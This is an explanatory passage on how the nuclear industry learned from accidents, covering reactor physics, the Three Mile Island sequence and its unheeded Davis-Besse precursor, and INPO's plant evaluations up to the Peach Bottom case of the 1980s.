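# How nuclear power learned from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

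## How reactor cores are damaged, and who is responsible for preventing it

Nuclear power plants make electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. About 450 power reactors operate in 31 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Much of what their operators do to learn from mistakes began after two accidents. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its fuel melted. In April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran out of control and exploded. American utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), within the year. After Chernobyl, governments signed a treaty on notifying each other of accidents, and the world's operators set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Before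 each accident, events at similar reactors had already shown part of what would go wrong. Why people learned so little from those events, and whether the new institutions did better, depends partly on physics and partly on who was responsible for paying attention to such events.

### Heat during operation and after shutdown

The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains the physics to trainees in *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. At steady power, each fission causes exactly one more on average. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. In American power reactors, the cooling water is also the moderator.

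Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing them into the core lowers the power and pulling them out raises it. If conditions approach a limit, the protection system stops the chain reaction by driving all the rods in within two to four seconds, which engineers call a scram.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the control rods stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. In March 2011, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany estimated it for the reactors at Fukushima in a public explainer, *Erklärung der Nachzerfallswärme eines Kernreaktors*. The figures below, in megawatts, are for unit 2 or unit 3, each a mid-sized reactor.

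| Time since scram | Share of full power | Heat (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| At scram | 6.6% | 157 |
| 1 minute | 3.2% | 76 |
| 44 minutes | 1.4% | 33 |
| 17 hours | 0.73% | 17 |
| 29 hours | 0.65% | 16 |
| 1 year | 0.21% | 5 |

Decay heat is about 3% of full power a minute after shutdown, a little over 1% after an hour and about 0.7% after a day. The NRC's *Decay Heat Changes to 50.46 and Appendix K* gives similar calculated values for American fuel, 3.3% after one minute and 1.3% after 67 minutes.

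Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out in 1948 that decay heat is roughly proportional to the time since shutdown raised to the power −0.2, so waiting ten times as long reduces it by only a little over a third. The later rows of the table follow this rule closely. The morning after shutdown, the core still produces 17 megawatts, a small percentage of its full power but enough to boil away about 28 tonnes of water an hour if the water arrives already at boiling point.

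Without cooling water, the fuel heats itself up. In normal operation, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, called cladding, are at about 340°C. The NRC teaches its trainees to expect cladding damage above roughly 980°C and significant fuel damage if temperatures stay above about 1,200°C. Near 1,200°C, the cladding's zirconium alloy also starts to react quickly with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. KIT puts the melting point of the cladding at about 1,850°C and that of the fuel at 2,400°C or higher. "Core damage" here means any overheating that breaks or melts the fuel.

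### The cooling circuit and the containment

Three Mile Island had a pressurised water reactor, the type that the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Systems* describes. Water at about 315°C circulates through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. Each of the main pumps moves around 100,000 gallons a minute, or more than six cubic metres a second. This primary water passes through the tubes of a steam generator and gives up its heat to a separate, secondary supply of water, which boils and drives the turbine. (In a boiling water reactor, the type at Fukushima, the steam forms in the core itself.)

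A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure in the primary circuit. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Heaters raise the pressure and a cold spray lowers it. If the spray is not enough, a relief valve opens and lets steam out. The valve should then close. If it sticks open, coolant keeps escaping from the circuit.

After a scram, heat still normally leaves through the steam generators, so an auxiliary system keeps feeding them water. If the primary circuit leaks, emergency systems inject water into it. High-pressure pumps deal with small leaks, where the pressure stays up. When the pressure drops fast, tanks pressurized with nitrogen empty into the circuit without electricity, and low-pressure pumps follow with large volumes. Each pumped system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. The NRC's *Pressurized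 Water Reactors* explains that on-site diesel generators take over if the grid fails. Losing both power sources is a serious problem even when every control rod is fully inserted.

Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the fuel and its cladding, the steel boundary of the cooling circuit, and the containment. The containment is a building with steel-lined concrete walls three to five feet thick, and sprays inside it condense escaping steam. It can keep a severely damaged core from causing a public disaster, which is roughly what happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, but it does not protect the core itself.

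### Loss of cooling and runaway power

A reactor core can be damaged in two ways that matter here. One is a loss of cooling, when the reactor makes more heat than the plant can remove. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Reactor Accidents* lists several cases before Three Mile Island. In 1966 a blockage stopped the flow of liquid sodium through part of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. In 1969 an experimental Swiss reactor at Lucens lost its carbon dioxide coolant, and some of its fuel melted too. Safety planning for water-cooled plants focuses mainly on the loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes from the circuit faster than the plant replaces it.

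The other cause of core damage is a runaway rise in power from the chain reaction. In 1961 an army technician at SL-1, a small test reactor in Idaho, apparently pulled out a control rod rapidly by hand. Power surged, causing a steam explosion, and he and two other army technicians died. At Chalk River in Canada in 1952, operator errors and a fault in the control rods raised the power, and the reactor's design meant that boiling in the coolant raised it further.

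The void coefficient measures that last effect, the change in the chain reaction as cooling water turns to steam. In reactors that use ordinary water as the moderator, steam bubbles slow fewer neutrons, so boiling lowers the power and tends to stabilize the reactor. In reactors with a different moderator, such as heavy water at Chalk River or graphite in the Soviet RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, the ordinary cooling water mainly absorbs neutrons, so boiling it off leaves more of them to cause fission. The coefficient is then positive, meaning that more steam raises the power, which produces more steam.

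A loss of cooling can leave operators much more time to act than a runaway reaction, which can be over in seconds. At Three Mile Island the relief valve stood open for almost two and a half hours, long enough for a crew who understood the situation to save the core. Training and good instruments should therefore help most against a loss of cooling, while the reactor's design and firm limits on how operators may run it should help most against a runaway. The distinction is not absolute, because operators can also put a reactor into the state from which it runs away.

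### Who does what

The utility, an electricity company, owns the plant, holds the licence and employs the operators. It usually bought the reactor from the vendor that designed it. In the United States, three vendors sold pressurised water reactors: Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. Babcock & Wilcox completed the fewest. Its plants included Three Mile Island, Oconee in South Carolina and Davis-Besse in Ohio, so a weakness at one of these was quite likely to exist at the others. The vendor was well placed to notice this, but the operators were not, because they worked for separate companies.

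The regulator licenses plants and can order changes or shut them down. In the United States, this job first went to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 told the Commission to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that these functions proved incompatible in a single agency. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The following year, the Commission approved construction of the Fermi reactor although its own panel of outside experts had reservations.

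The Commission also licensed plants in two stages. A utility could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could settle open questions before it received a licence to operate. Staff judged each application on its own because designs were still changing. That was defensible in the 1950s, but it led to reactors that differed in many details. Congress split the agency, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975 with no duty to promote the industry.

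At the international level, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has limited powers over safety. It writes standards, and it sends review teams to plants only when a government asks. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, relies on countries reporting to one another and has no sanctions, as the World Nuclear Association points out. Responsibility for a reactor stays with its operator and the state where it stands. INPO and WANO differ from the IAEA in that the operators themselves belong to them and fund them.

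### Why near misses have to do the teaching

Most industries learn a good deal from their accidents, but nuclear power has had too few to do the same. *Nuclear Reactor Accidents* lists nine major reactor accidents worldwide between 1952 and 1986, excluding those on submarines and those in the Soviet bloc other than Chernobyl. Six happened in experimental, military or prototype reactors, and three at ordinary power stations. One of those three, a 1975 wiring fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, did not damage the core.

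A single plant's record without core damage is weak evidence that it is safe. Forty years without core damage rules out, at the 95% level, only rates above about one in 13 years, so the record is still compatible with an intolerable rate of one in 20 years. A hundred reactors running for ten years without an accident rule out only rates above about one per 330 years of reactor operation, and nobody wants to wait for more operating data to learn whether the true rate is lower.

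Serious accidents usually require several failures together, and some of those failures occur together far more often than all of them do. In a hypothetical example, a plant loses its normal feedwater once a year, a relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the crew misreads the situation in one of ten such cases. Core damage then occurs once in 500 reactor-years, but the valve sticks open once in 50. A country with 50 reactors would get a warning from a stuck valve about once a year, and have an accident about once a decade.

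Engineers call an event a precursor if it contains part of the sequence that could lead to a serious accident. The IAEA's advisory group on safety wrote in *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) that precursors "would nearly always precede a serious accident". It added that reports of them are especially valuable to countries with only a few plants, which have little experience of their own. An accident could still happen without a precursor, for example if a flood bigger than any on record hit a plant whose equipment had never given trouble.

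The NRC has looked for precursors systematically since 1979, after an outside review group, the Lewis Committee, proposed the idea in 1978. According to *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents, 1986*, its analysts search for rare initiating events and equipment failures that could have left the core without enough cooling if one or more further failures had followed. They then place each event on a branching diagram of what could have happened next and estimate how likely core damage was from that point. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the first set of diagrams was too limited for some events, and that analysts had to draw new ones for them. An event now counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what had already failed, was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in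 a thousand.

But a precursor prevents nothing by itself. Four things have to happen first.

Somebody has to notice a near miss, which is easy to overlook because it ends well. The reactor shuts down, no radioactive material escapes, and the staff have good reason to repair the part and restart.

Somebody has to analyse the incident and ask what would have happened with one more failure, a less alert crew, or a plant running at higher power.

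When something goes wrong at one plant, somebody has to tell the other plants where it could happen. Those plants may belong to a different company, be in a different country, or use different names for the same equipment. The tanks that Westinghouse called cold leg accumulators were called core flood tanks at a Babcock & Wilcox plant and safety injection tanks at a Combustion Engineering plant.

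Finally, somebody has to act on it by replacing a valve, rewriting a procedure or retraining the crews. The utility usually pays, even if its own plant has never had the problem.

Current international rules follow much the same path. A draft guide from the IAEA (2025) quotes the existing requirement that regulators arrange for operating experience, including that of other countries, to be analyzed and for the lessons to be shared and used. Operating experience is the record of failures and near misses at running plants. The guide's wording assumes that someone has noticed and reported the event. A warning is wasted if reporting, analysis, sharing or use fails, and different steps failed in the cases that follow.

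### How plants exchanged experience in the 1970s

In the 1970s, American utilities had to report unscheduled events to the NRC, which already sent plants notices about problems found elsewhere. *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes this notice programme as expanding after 1979. A separate system collected reports of component failures, but utilities did not have to take part. President Carter had asked the NRC to make participation compulsory, and the NRC was still considering his request at the start of 1979.

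The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was supposed to use reports of events at nuclear plants to spot safety problems, make decisions and inform the public about operating experience. On 26 January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities*. The GAO recommended changes to give the NRC reasonable assurance of promptly finding all the safety problems in the reports. It also wanted formal rulemaking to settle soon whether failure reporting should be compulsory.

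The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collected an enormous amount of information but had no systematic method of searching it for danger signals. It recommended a programme to look for patterns in abnormal events, with clear rules on what utilities must report and clear summaries sent back to them. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, reprints this recommendation in a guide to good practice. The NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* describes the response, a plan to establish one integrated programme covering utilities, vendors, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the NRC itself, with foreign experience included.

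Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a crew at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant faced a valve stuck open and conflicting instrument readings, but worked out what was happening in time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, nobody shared that near miss with the operators at Three Mile Island.

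## Three Mile Island, 1979: the warnings that did not reach the operators

On the morning of 28 March 1979, the second of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, was running at 97% power. Staff from its owner, the utility Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed), were working on a polisher, one of the machines that clean the feedwater on its way to the steam generators. Resin had clogged a pipe, and they were using air and water to clear it. Water probably leaked into the air lines that control the polishers' valves, as it had at least twice before at this reactor, and the valves shut. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the feedwater pumps began to stop.

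### A leak that looked like too much water

Without feedwater, the steam generators could not carry away the reactor's heat. The turbine shut down, the primary water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve on top of the pressurizer. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Up to this point the plant had behaved as designed. The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. The indicator light in the control room showed the electrical signal to the valve, not the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had closed.

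Two other valves, on the emergency feedwater lines, were closed when they should have been open. A maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that showed this, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They took eight minutes to find and open the valves. The delay did little harm to the reactor, but it distracted them while the leak continued.

Two minutes in, the low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This would have been enough to protect the core. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the plant had no gauge for the level in the reactor itself. A high pressurizer level normally means that the circuit has plenty of water. This time, the pressurizer had a hole at the top, and its level rose while the circuit was emptying. The pressure fell until water in the circuit began to boil,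 and since steam takes up much more room than water, the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer.

Operators learned in training never to let the circuit "go solid", meaning fill completely with water and lose its cushion of steam. So about four and a half minutes into the accident, operator Edward Frederick shut off one injection pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators also began draining water from the circuit. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the coolant escaped.

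The operators had other evidence of a leak. The pipe leading from the relief valve reached about 140°C, and one of the plant's procedures listed 93°C as a sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so they were used to a hot pipe. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the containment sump. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. George Kunder, a senior engineer who arrived at about 4:45, had never seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low.

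Shortly after five o'clock, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared that the pumps or pipes would break, and by 5:41 they had turned off all four pumps. Until then, the moving mixture of steam and water had cooled the fuel. Afterwards the steam separated out, the water sank below the top of the core, and the exposed fuel began to overheat.

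At 6:22 someone closed the block valve, a backup in the same line as the relief valve. The relief valve had been open for two hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagreed about who had suggested closing the block valve. The leak stopped, but the operators did not turn the injection pumps back up for almost another hour. By then as much as two-thirds of the core had probably been out of the water.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), or Kemeny Commission, estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The hot cladding reacted with steam and produced roughly half a tonne of hydrogen, which burned in the containment that afternoon without breaching it. The commission thought that at most a few tons of fuel had melted, but when engineers opened the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half of the core had melted.

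The core released millions of curies of radioactive iodine, but only 13 to 17 curies reached the environment. A much larger quantity of noble gases also escaped, but these do not build up in the body. One projection was 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles, compared with about 325,000 expected without the accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

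### The same valve at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, also a Babcock & Wilcox plant. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the injection pumps, apparently because they trusted the level reading. The operators at Three Mile Island would make the same mistake, but at Davis-Besse it did not damage the fuel.

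Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, so its core probably had about a tenth as much decay heat to remove as the core at Three Mile Island. Its operators also closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, a seventh of the time it took at Three Mile Island.

It is hard to know whether low power or the closing of the block valve after 20 minutes did more to protect Davis-Besse. Three Mile Island had been running at nearly full power, and its core stayed covered for more than an hour and a half even with the injection pumps cut back. This suggests that closing the valve that early might have saved Davis-Besse at full power too. But the operators there had no instruction that would have led them to close it, and another crew might easily have taken longer. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered,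 possibly with damage to the fuel.

### Thirteen months at Babcock & Wilcox

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the vendor, had investigated the event at Davis-Besse. On 1 November 1977 he wrote to colleagues that the company should give its customers clearer guidance on when to leave the injection pumps running. Frank Walters, who worked in customer service, replied that the operators had responded correctly given their training. He also worried that Kelly's advice would cause the circuit to fill completely with water.

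Bert Dunn, who ran the group that analysed emergency cooling, then took up Kelly's point. In February 1978 he wrote the memo that contains the warning about full power, and asked the company to tell operators when they could safely cut back injection. Operators would judge this by the water's temperature and pressure, not by the level in the pressurizer. After discussing the memo with colleagues, he sent a revised version a week later.

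The department that dealt with customers did not send out the instruction. In August its manager, Donald Hallman, asked Bruce Karrasch's group whether leaving the pumps on might cause harm by filling the circuit. Nobody had settled the question by the following March, and the Kemeny Commission said Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks".

None of these people ignored the problem, and Walters and Hallman had a reasonable objection. A circuit full of water is harder to control, and water forced through valves built for steam can damage them. But nobody in particular was responsible for weighing the risk of damaging a valve against the risk of uncovering the core, and as far as the record shows, nobody had a deadline. While engineers discussed whether the instruction was exactly right, operators at other plants kept the old training, which was dangerously wrong for this kind of leak.

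An outside engineer, Carlyle Michelson of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, reached the same conclusion. He worked out that a small leak could make the pressurizer level rise while the pressure fell, and asked how operators would respond. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978, took nine months to answer, and never told its other customers, although its own engineers had raised much the same concern after Davis-Besse.

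Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that the company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed in its training courses that a valve stuck open is a small loss-of-coolant accident. An operator who knew about these failures might have been slower to trust the indicator light.

### What the NRC did with its own information

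The NRC also had most of the relevant information but did not notify the utilities. It had investigated the Davis-Besse event, and in January 1978 one of its officials pointed out that operators were likely to make the wrong move in an accident of this kind. It had also received Michelson's analysis.

When the NRC did publish a description of Davis-Besse, it listed the event under "valve malfunction" and left out that the operators had interrupted the injection pumps. A reader at another plant would reasonably have checked the valve, but would have learned nothing about what to do when it stuck.

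In 1978, James Creswell, an NRC inspector, tried to get his office to address the operators' interruption of injection, but nothing happened for about five months. He then used the agency's open-door policy to go directly to two of its commissioners, who thought the matter worth pursuing and met him one week before the accident.

The Kemeny Commission traced this partly to how the NRC was organised. Its main offices exchanged little information, and nobody systematically searched the utilities' reports, so spotting a pattern depended on individuals remembering earlier events. The companies also had a financial reason not to report problems that might lead to stricter rules.

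The agency's classifications also led it to overlook some problems. Licensing reviews concentrated on equipment that the utility, with the NRC's approval, had labelled "safety-related". At Three Mile Island neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it had this label, in each case because the other valve was there. The NRC therefore did not normally inspect either valve or require a backup.

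Another label, "generic", covered safety problems that several plants shared, and the NRC could license a plant without resolving them. In 1976 its outside advisory committee asked for further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before Three Mile Island's second reactor went into commercial operation. The staff labelled this a generic issue, and the reactor got its operating licence in 1978 with the question still open.

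### What the investigators concluded

The NRC's inspection office concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss-of-coolant accident. The Kemeny Commission agreed that leaving the injection pumps on would have prevented the core damage, but did not think this explained much. The operators had not recognised the loss-of-coolant accident, so they had no reason to use those procedures. The procedures were also confusing, and the one for a stuck relief valve included no warning that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve.

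The Kemeny Commission saw the basic problems as "people-related", and by people it meant managers, the vendor and the regulator as well as the operators. Designers and regulators had put most of their effort into the sudden break of a very large pipe, where automatic equipment has to act before anyone can think. Small leaks are much more common and develop slowly, so handling them depends on people understanding what is happening. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, said the prevailing view was that the operator was "a force for good" who could only improve matters.

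Nobody had clear responsibility for the operators' training. The Kemeny Commission noted that Met Ed was legally responsible but lacked the expertise, so it hired Babcock & Wilcox to teach parts of the programme. Babcock & Wilcox had the expertise but answered only for its own parts. The training the operators got was probably adequate for running the plant normally. It did not prepare them for an accident in which two instruments seemed to contradict each other. (Training changed a great deal afterwards, above all in its use of simulators.)

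The Commission also complained of a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised important safety questions and sometimes studied them, but did not reach a decision or get the lessons to those who needed them. For these reasons, it thought an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". That is hard to prove from one accident, but nine stuck valves and an earlier crew that had made the same mistake are good evidence that it was likely.

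The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry from an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, partly to avoid a conflict of interest. His *NRC Special Inquiry on TMI (Rogovin Report)* (1980) concentrated on the technical course of the accident and on the NRC's own regulation, while the Kemeny Commission also examined emergency planning and what officials told the public. Rogovin agreed with the commission on the main point, that the worst deficiencies were in management, not hardware.

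The two inquiries differed more on how close the accident had come to disaster. Rogovin judged that if the block valve had stayed open for another 30 to 60 minutes, much of the fuel would have begun to melt and officials would have had to evacuate thousands of people. The Kemeny Commission calculated that even after a full meltdown, the containment and the bedrock would probably have held in most of the radioactivity, though it said it could not be certain. Engineers later found that about half of the core had melted without breaching the reactor vessel or the containment, which made both estimates partly out of date.

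GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) compared eight investigations, most of which blamed a combination of equipment failures, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The report added that the NRC had known of many of these deficiencies for some time, but had not considered most of them important because of its approach to licensing.

Bruce Babbitt, a member of the Kemeny Commission, thought the commission had not gone far enough. In a supplemental view, he wrote that the most serious question left open was who should be allowed to run nuclear plants. The industry partly answered this by founding INPO to inspect its members.

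### Would a warning have reached the control room?

The first two of the four steps that turn a near miss into a prevented accident went fairly well after Davis-Besse. Several people noticed that the operators had made a dangerous mistake, and Dunn and Michelson analysed it correctly. The third step, telling the other plants, failed separately at Babcock & Wilcox and at the NRC. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, Met Ed later filed a $4 billion claim against the NRC, arguing that the agency had caused its losses by failing to pass on what had happened at Davis-Besse. The NRC's commissioners rejected the claim.

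The Kemeny Commission thought Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if his company had heeded it. This is plausible, because the instruction was short and would have applied within minutes of the accident's start. But Met Ed would first have had to pass it on to its operators.

At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports from other plants, and nobody had taught them how. Forwarding a report to the right person sometimes took several months. It could then wait several more because the man in the training department who was supposed to review it had other work. The department held one two-hour class a year on operating experience from other plants. A direct and urgent letter from the vendor might well have reached the operators despite these obstacles, but a routine notice about a valve malfunction in Ohio probably would not have.

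Met Ed also had trouble with the fourth step, acting on a warning, even when the warning came from its own plant. About a year before the accident, the relief valve at the same reactor had stuck open. The company responded by installing the indicator light that misled the operators in 1979. Its procedures required operators to close the block valve when the pipe behind the relief valve went above 54°C. The pipe had been hotter than that for weeks, but the block valve was still open on 28 March. The polishers probably set off the accident, and the company had taken no effective action on them in the preceding 18 months.

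The NRC sent out its first bulletin on 1 April, days after the accident, and a fuller one on 5 April. The second, *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), listed six human, design and mechanical failures. The agency took longer to get its advice right. It first told operators not to override automatic safety systems under any circumstances, and to keep injecting water regardless of the reactor vessel's pressure and temperature limits, but soon had to modify these instructions. In April it told plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running once injection had started, and in July it told them to shut the pumps off.

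## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: how the US industry came to inspect itself

American utilities founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island and two months after the Kemeny Commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". They gave it the job of inspecting their plants, grading each one and pressing its chief executive to correct whatever the inspectors found. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since.

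### Hostages of each other

Before the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities kept to themselves. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees reported that officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony". After the accident, the utilities saw how much they depended on one another. If a badly run plant melted its core, the public and the government might turn against all nuclear plants. A utility that ran its own reactors well could then lose its investment because of a plant several states away that it had no right to enter. Rees wrote that the utilities joined forces against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

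The NRC could not remove this threat for the utilities, because it enforced only minimum standards. Their own inspectorate would let the better utilities inspect the worse ones and put pressure on the people in charge.

Federal law also made the utilities pay for each other's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a plant's owner can owe the public after an accident. Congress amended it in 1975 so that every company with a large reactor must help cover damages above the owner's private insurance, up to a set amount for each reactor it runs. That amount was $5 million in 1979 and is now more than $150 million.

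The shared liability probably mattered less in 1979 than the fear of losing the plants. A utility with three reactors risked $15 million, while a single new reactor cost hundreds of millions, and the damages from Three Mile Island never grew so large that the other utilities had to contribute. The industry was already in trouble. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a later president of INPO, counted 237 reactor orders between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancellations, with billions of dollars lost.

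Ellis gave W. S. Lee of Duke Power much of the credit for getting the utilities to act on their shared interest, and described membership as an ultimatum. Lee's company ran Oconee, which, like Three Mile Island, had Babcock & Wilcox reactors. It also helped that the utilities served separate regions and competed little, so they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers.

INPO is a non-profit corporation based in Atlanta. Chief executives of the member utilities fill nearly all the seats on its board, which elects the president and approves the budget. Members pay dues according to how many sites and reactors they have. In January 2025, according to a chapter INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), it had 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, including people on loan from utilities. It also expected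 to borrow some 650 people from the industry that year for short assignments.

### Inside a plant evaluation

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described an INPO evaluation in detail in *Lessons Learned*. At that time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

An evaluation team had about 20 people. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and a third were utility staff on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one evaluation and could not come from the utility under review.

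The team first spent two weeks analysing data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site, watching people run and maintain the plant and testing control room crews in a simulator. If the plant was starting up or shutting down, the team tried to watch that too. It also looked at matters that involved several departments, such as how well the plant used operating experience from elsewhere. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking. The team spent another week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and perhaps one more going through it with INPO's president.

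The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. There, the evaluators often add impressions they cannot fully document, hoping the company will deal with a weakness before it causes an event. The plant responds to the written report by describing the actions it plans, and INPO follows up on them.

INPO also gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, usually in November, it holds a conference for chief executives, where its president privately tells only the utility chief executives the grade of every site. According to the oil spill commission, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15%, which would be seven to ten sites, had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 was supposed to lead to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the conference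 dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 and did not mention the rest.

The executives thought this worked. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant and knew less about its coal plants. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. People who run a system tend to praise it, but Morris's comparison is informative because he was responsible for both kinds of plant and only the nuclear one could embarrass him in front of his peers.

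A poor grade also costs money. Utilities insure their property, clean-up costs and lost power with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers, which charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. NEIL also requires customers to be active members of INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had tried arranging its own oversight when the oil spill commission looked into it, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly consider withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO. Losing cover would probably worry a utility more than paying a higher premium.

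INPO has since changed the routine. A full team of 18 to 25 people now carries out a peer review under the rules of WANO, which copied INPO's method. Halfway between two of these reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit, which needs only four people at a plant that is doing well. Between visits, an INPO employee responsible for about six sites follows each plant's data and steps in if performance slips. In January 2026, Jeff Place, the INPO executive vice president who leads its work with the utilities, said that nearly 70% of sites were in the category that gets the least attention (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). INPO wants to reach 90% by 2030. This lets it concentrate on weak plants, but fewer outsiders inspect the good ones in person, and some problems do not appear in a plant's self-reported data.

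### Event reports

Plants must also report failures and mistakes to INPO. The most urgent reports are due within six working days of discovery, and the least urgent within 90 days. INPO's staff screen and label each report, now with help from artificial intelligence, and judge how serious the event was and whether it could happen elsewhere. If other plants could learn from it, INPO posts the lesson on a members-only website. According to the oil spill commission, it removes the plant's name first.

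Leaving out the name makes it easier for a plant to admit a mistake. An operator in another state needs to know what the instruments showed and what the crew did, but usually doesn't need to know which utility employed them.

INPO issues the most important lessons as INPO Event Reports, which have four levels. Levels 3 and 4 only inform members of events or trends, while Levels 1 and 2 contain recommendations that members must act on. Evaluators check on their next visit whether a plant has done so effectively. In 2017 and 2018, for example, teams of one INPO fuel specialist and two peers visited plants where fuel rods had recently failed. INPO circulated the causes in mid-2018, and in 2019 it used a Level 2 report to set a new standard for preventing debris in the cooling water from damaging fuel.

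INPO has most clearly improved the last of the four steps between a near miss and a prevented accident, which is acting on the warning. Before Three Mile Island, a utility could read about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and do nothing, and no one would have come to ask why. The earlier steps still depend on judgement. An INPO analyst could still classify an operators' error as a valve malfunction, as the NRC did after Davis-Besse, and rate the event too low.

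A utility can also receive the right lesson and ignore it, at least for a while. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania, did so in the 1980s.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Much of the evidence comes from a letter that Zack Pate, then president of INPO, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board in January 1988. He marked it private and confidential, but asked the company to share it with the NRC. Austin, the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded it with some of INPO's notes (Austin 1988). INPO normally keeps its evaluations secret, so the letter gives a rare inside view of one, though from INPO's side of the argument.

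In December 1984, INPO's team found clear evidence of decline at Peach Bottom. Supervisors would not confront people whose work was poor, and plant managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they tried to enforce higher standards. INPO reported this to the chief executive and chief operating officer, and scheduled the next evaluation earlier than usual.

That evaluation, in December 1985, found many of the same problems. One evaluator noted that managers did not watch and coach their staff enough, and referred to a related finding from 1984. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent them a special letter about it.

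In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods. Pate went to Philadelphia to tell the two executives, among other things, that they had not trained their operators on similar earlier events at other plants. The NRC was also losing patience. Its assessment that June criticised the company's managers for concentrating on compliance rather than looking for the root causes of problems. INPO inspected again in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately.

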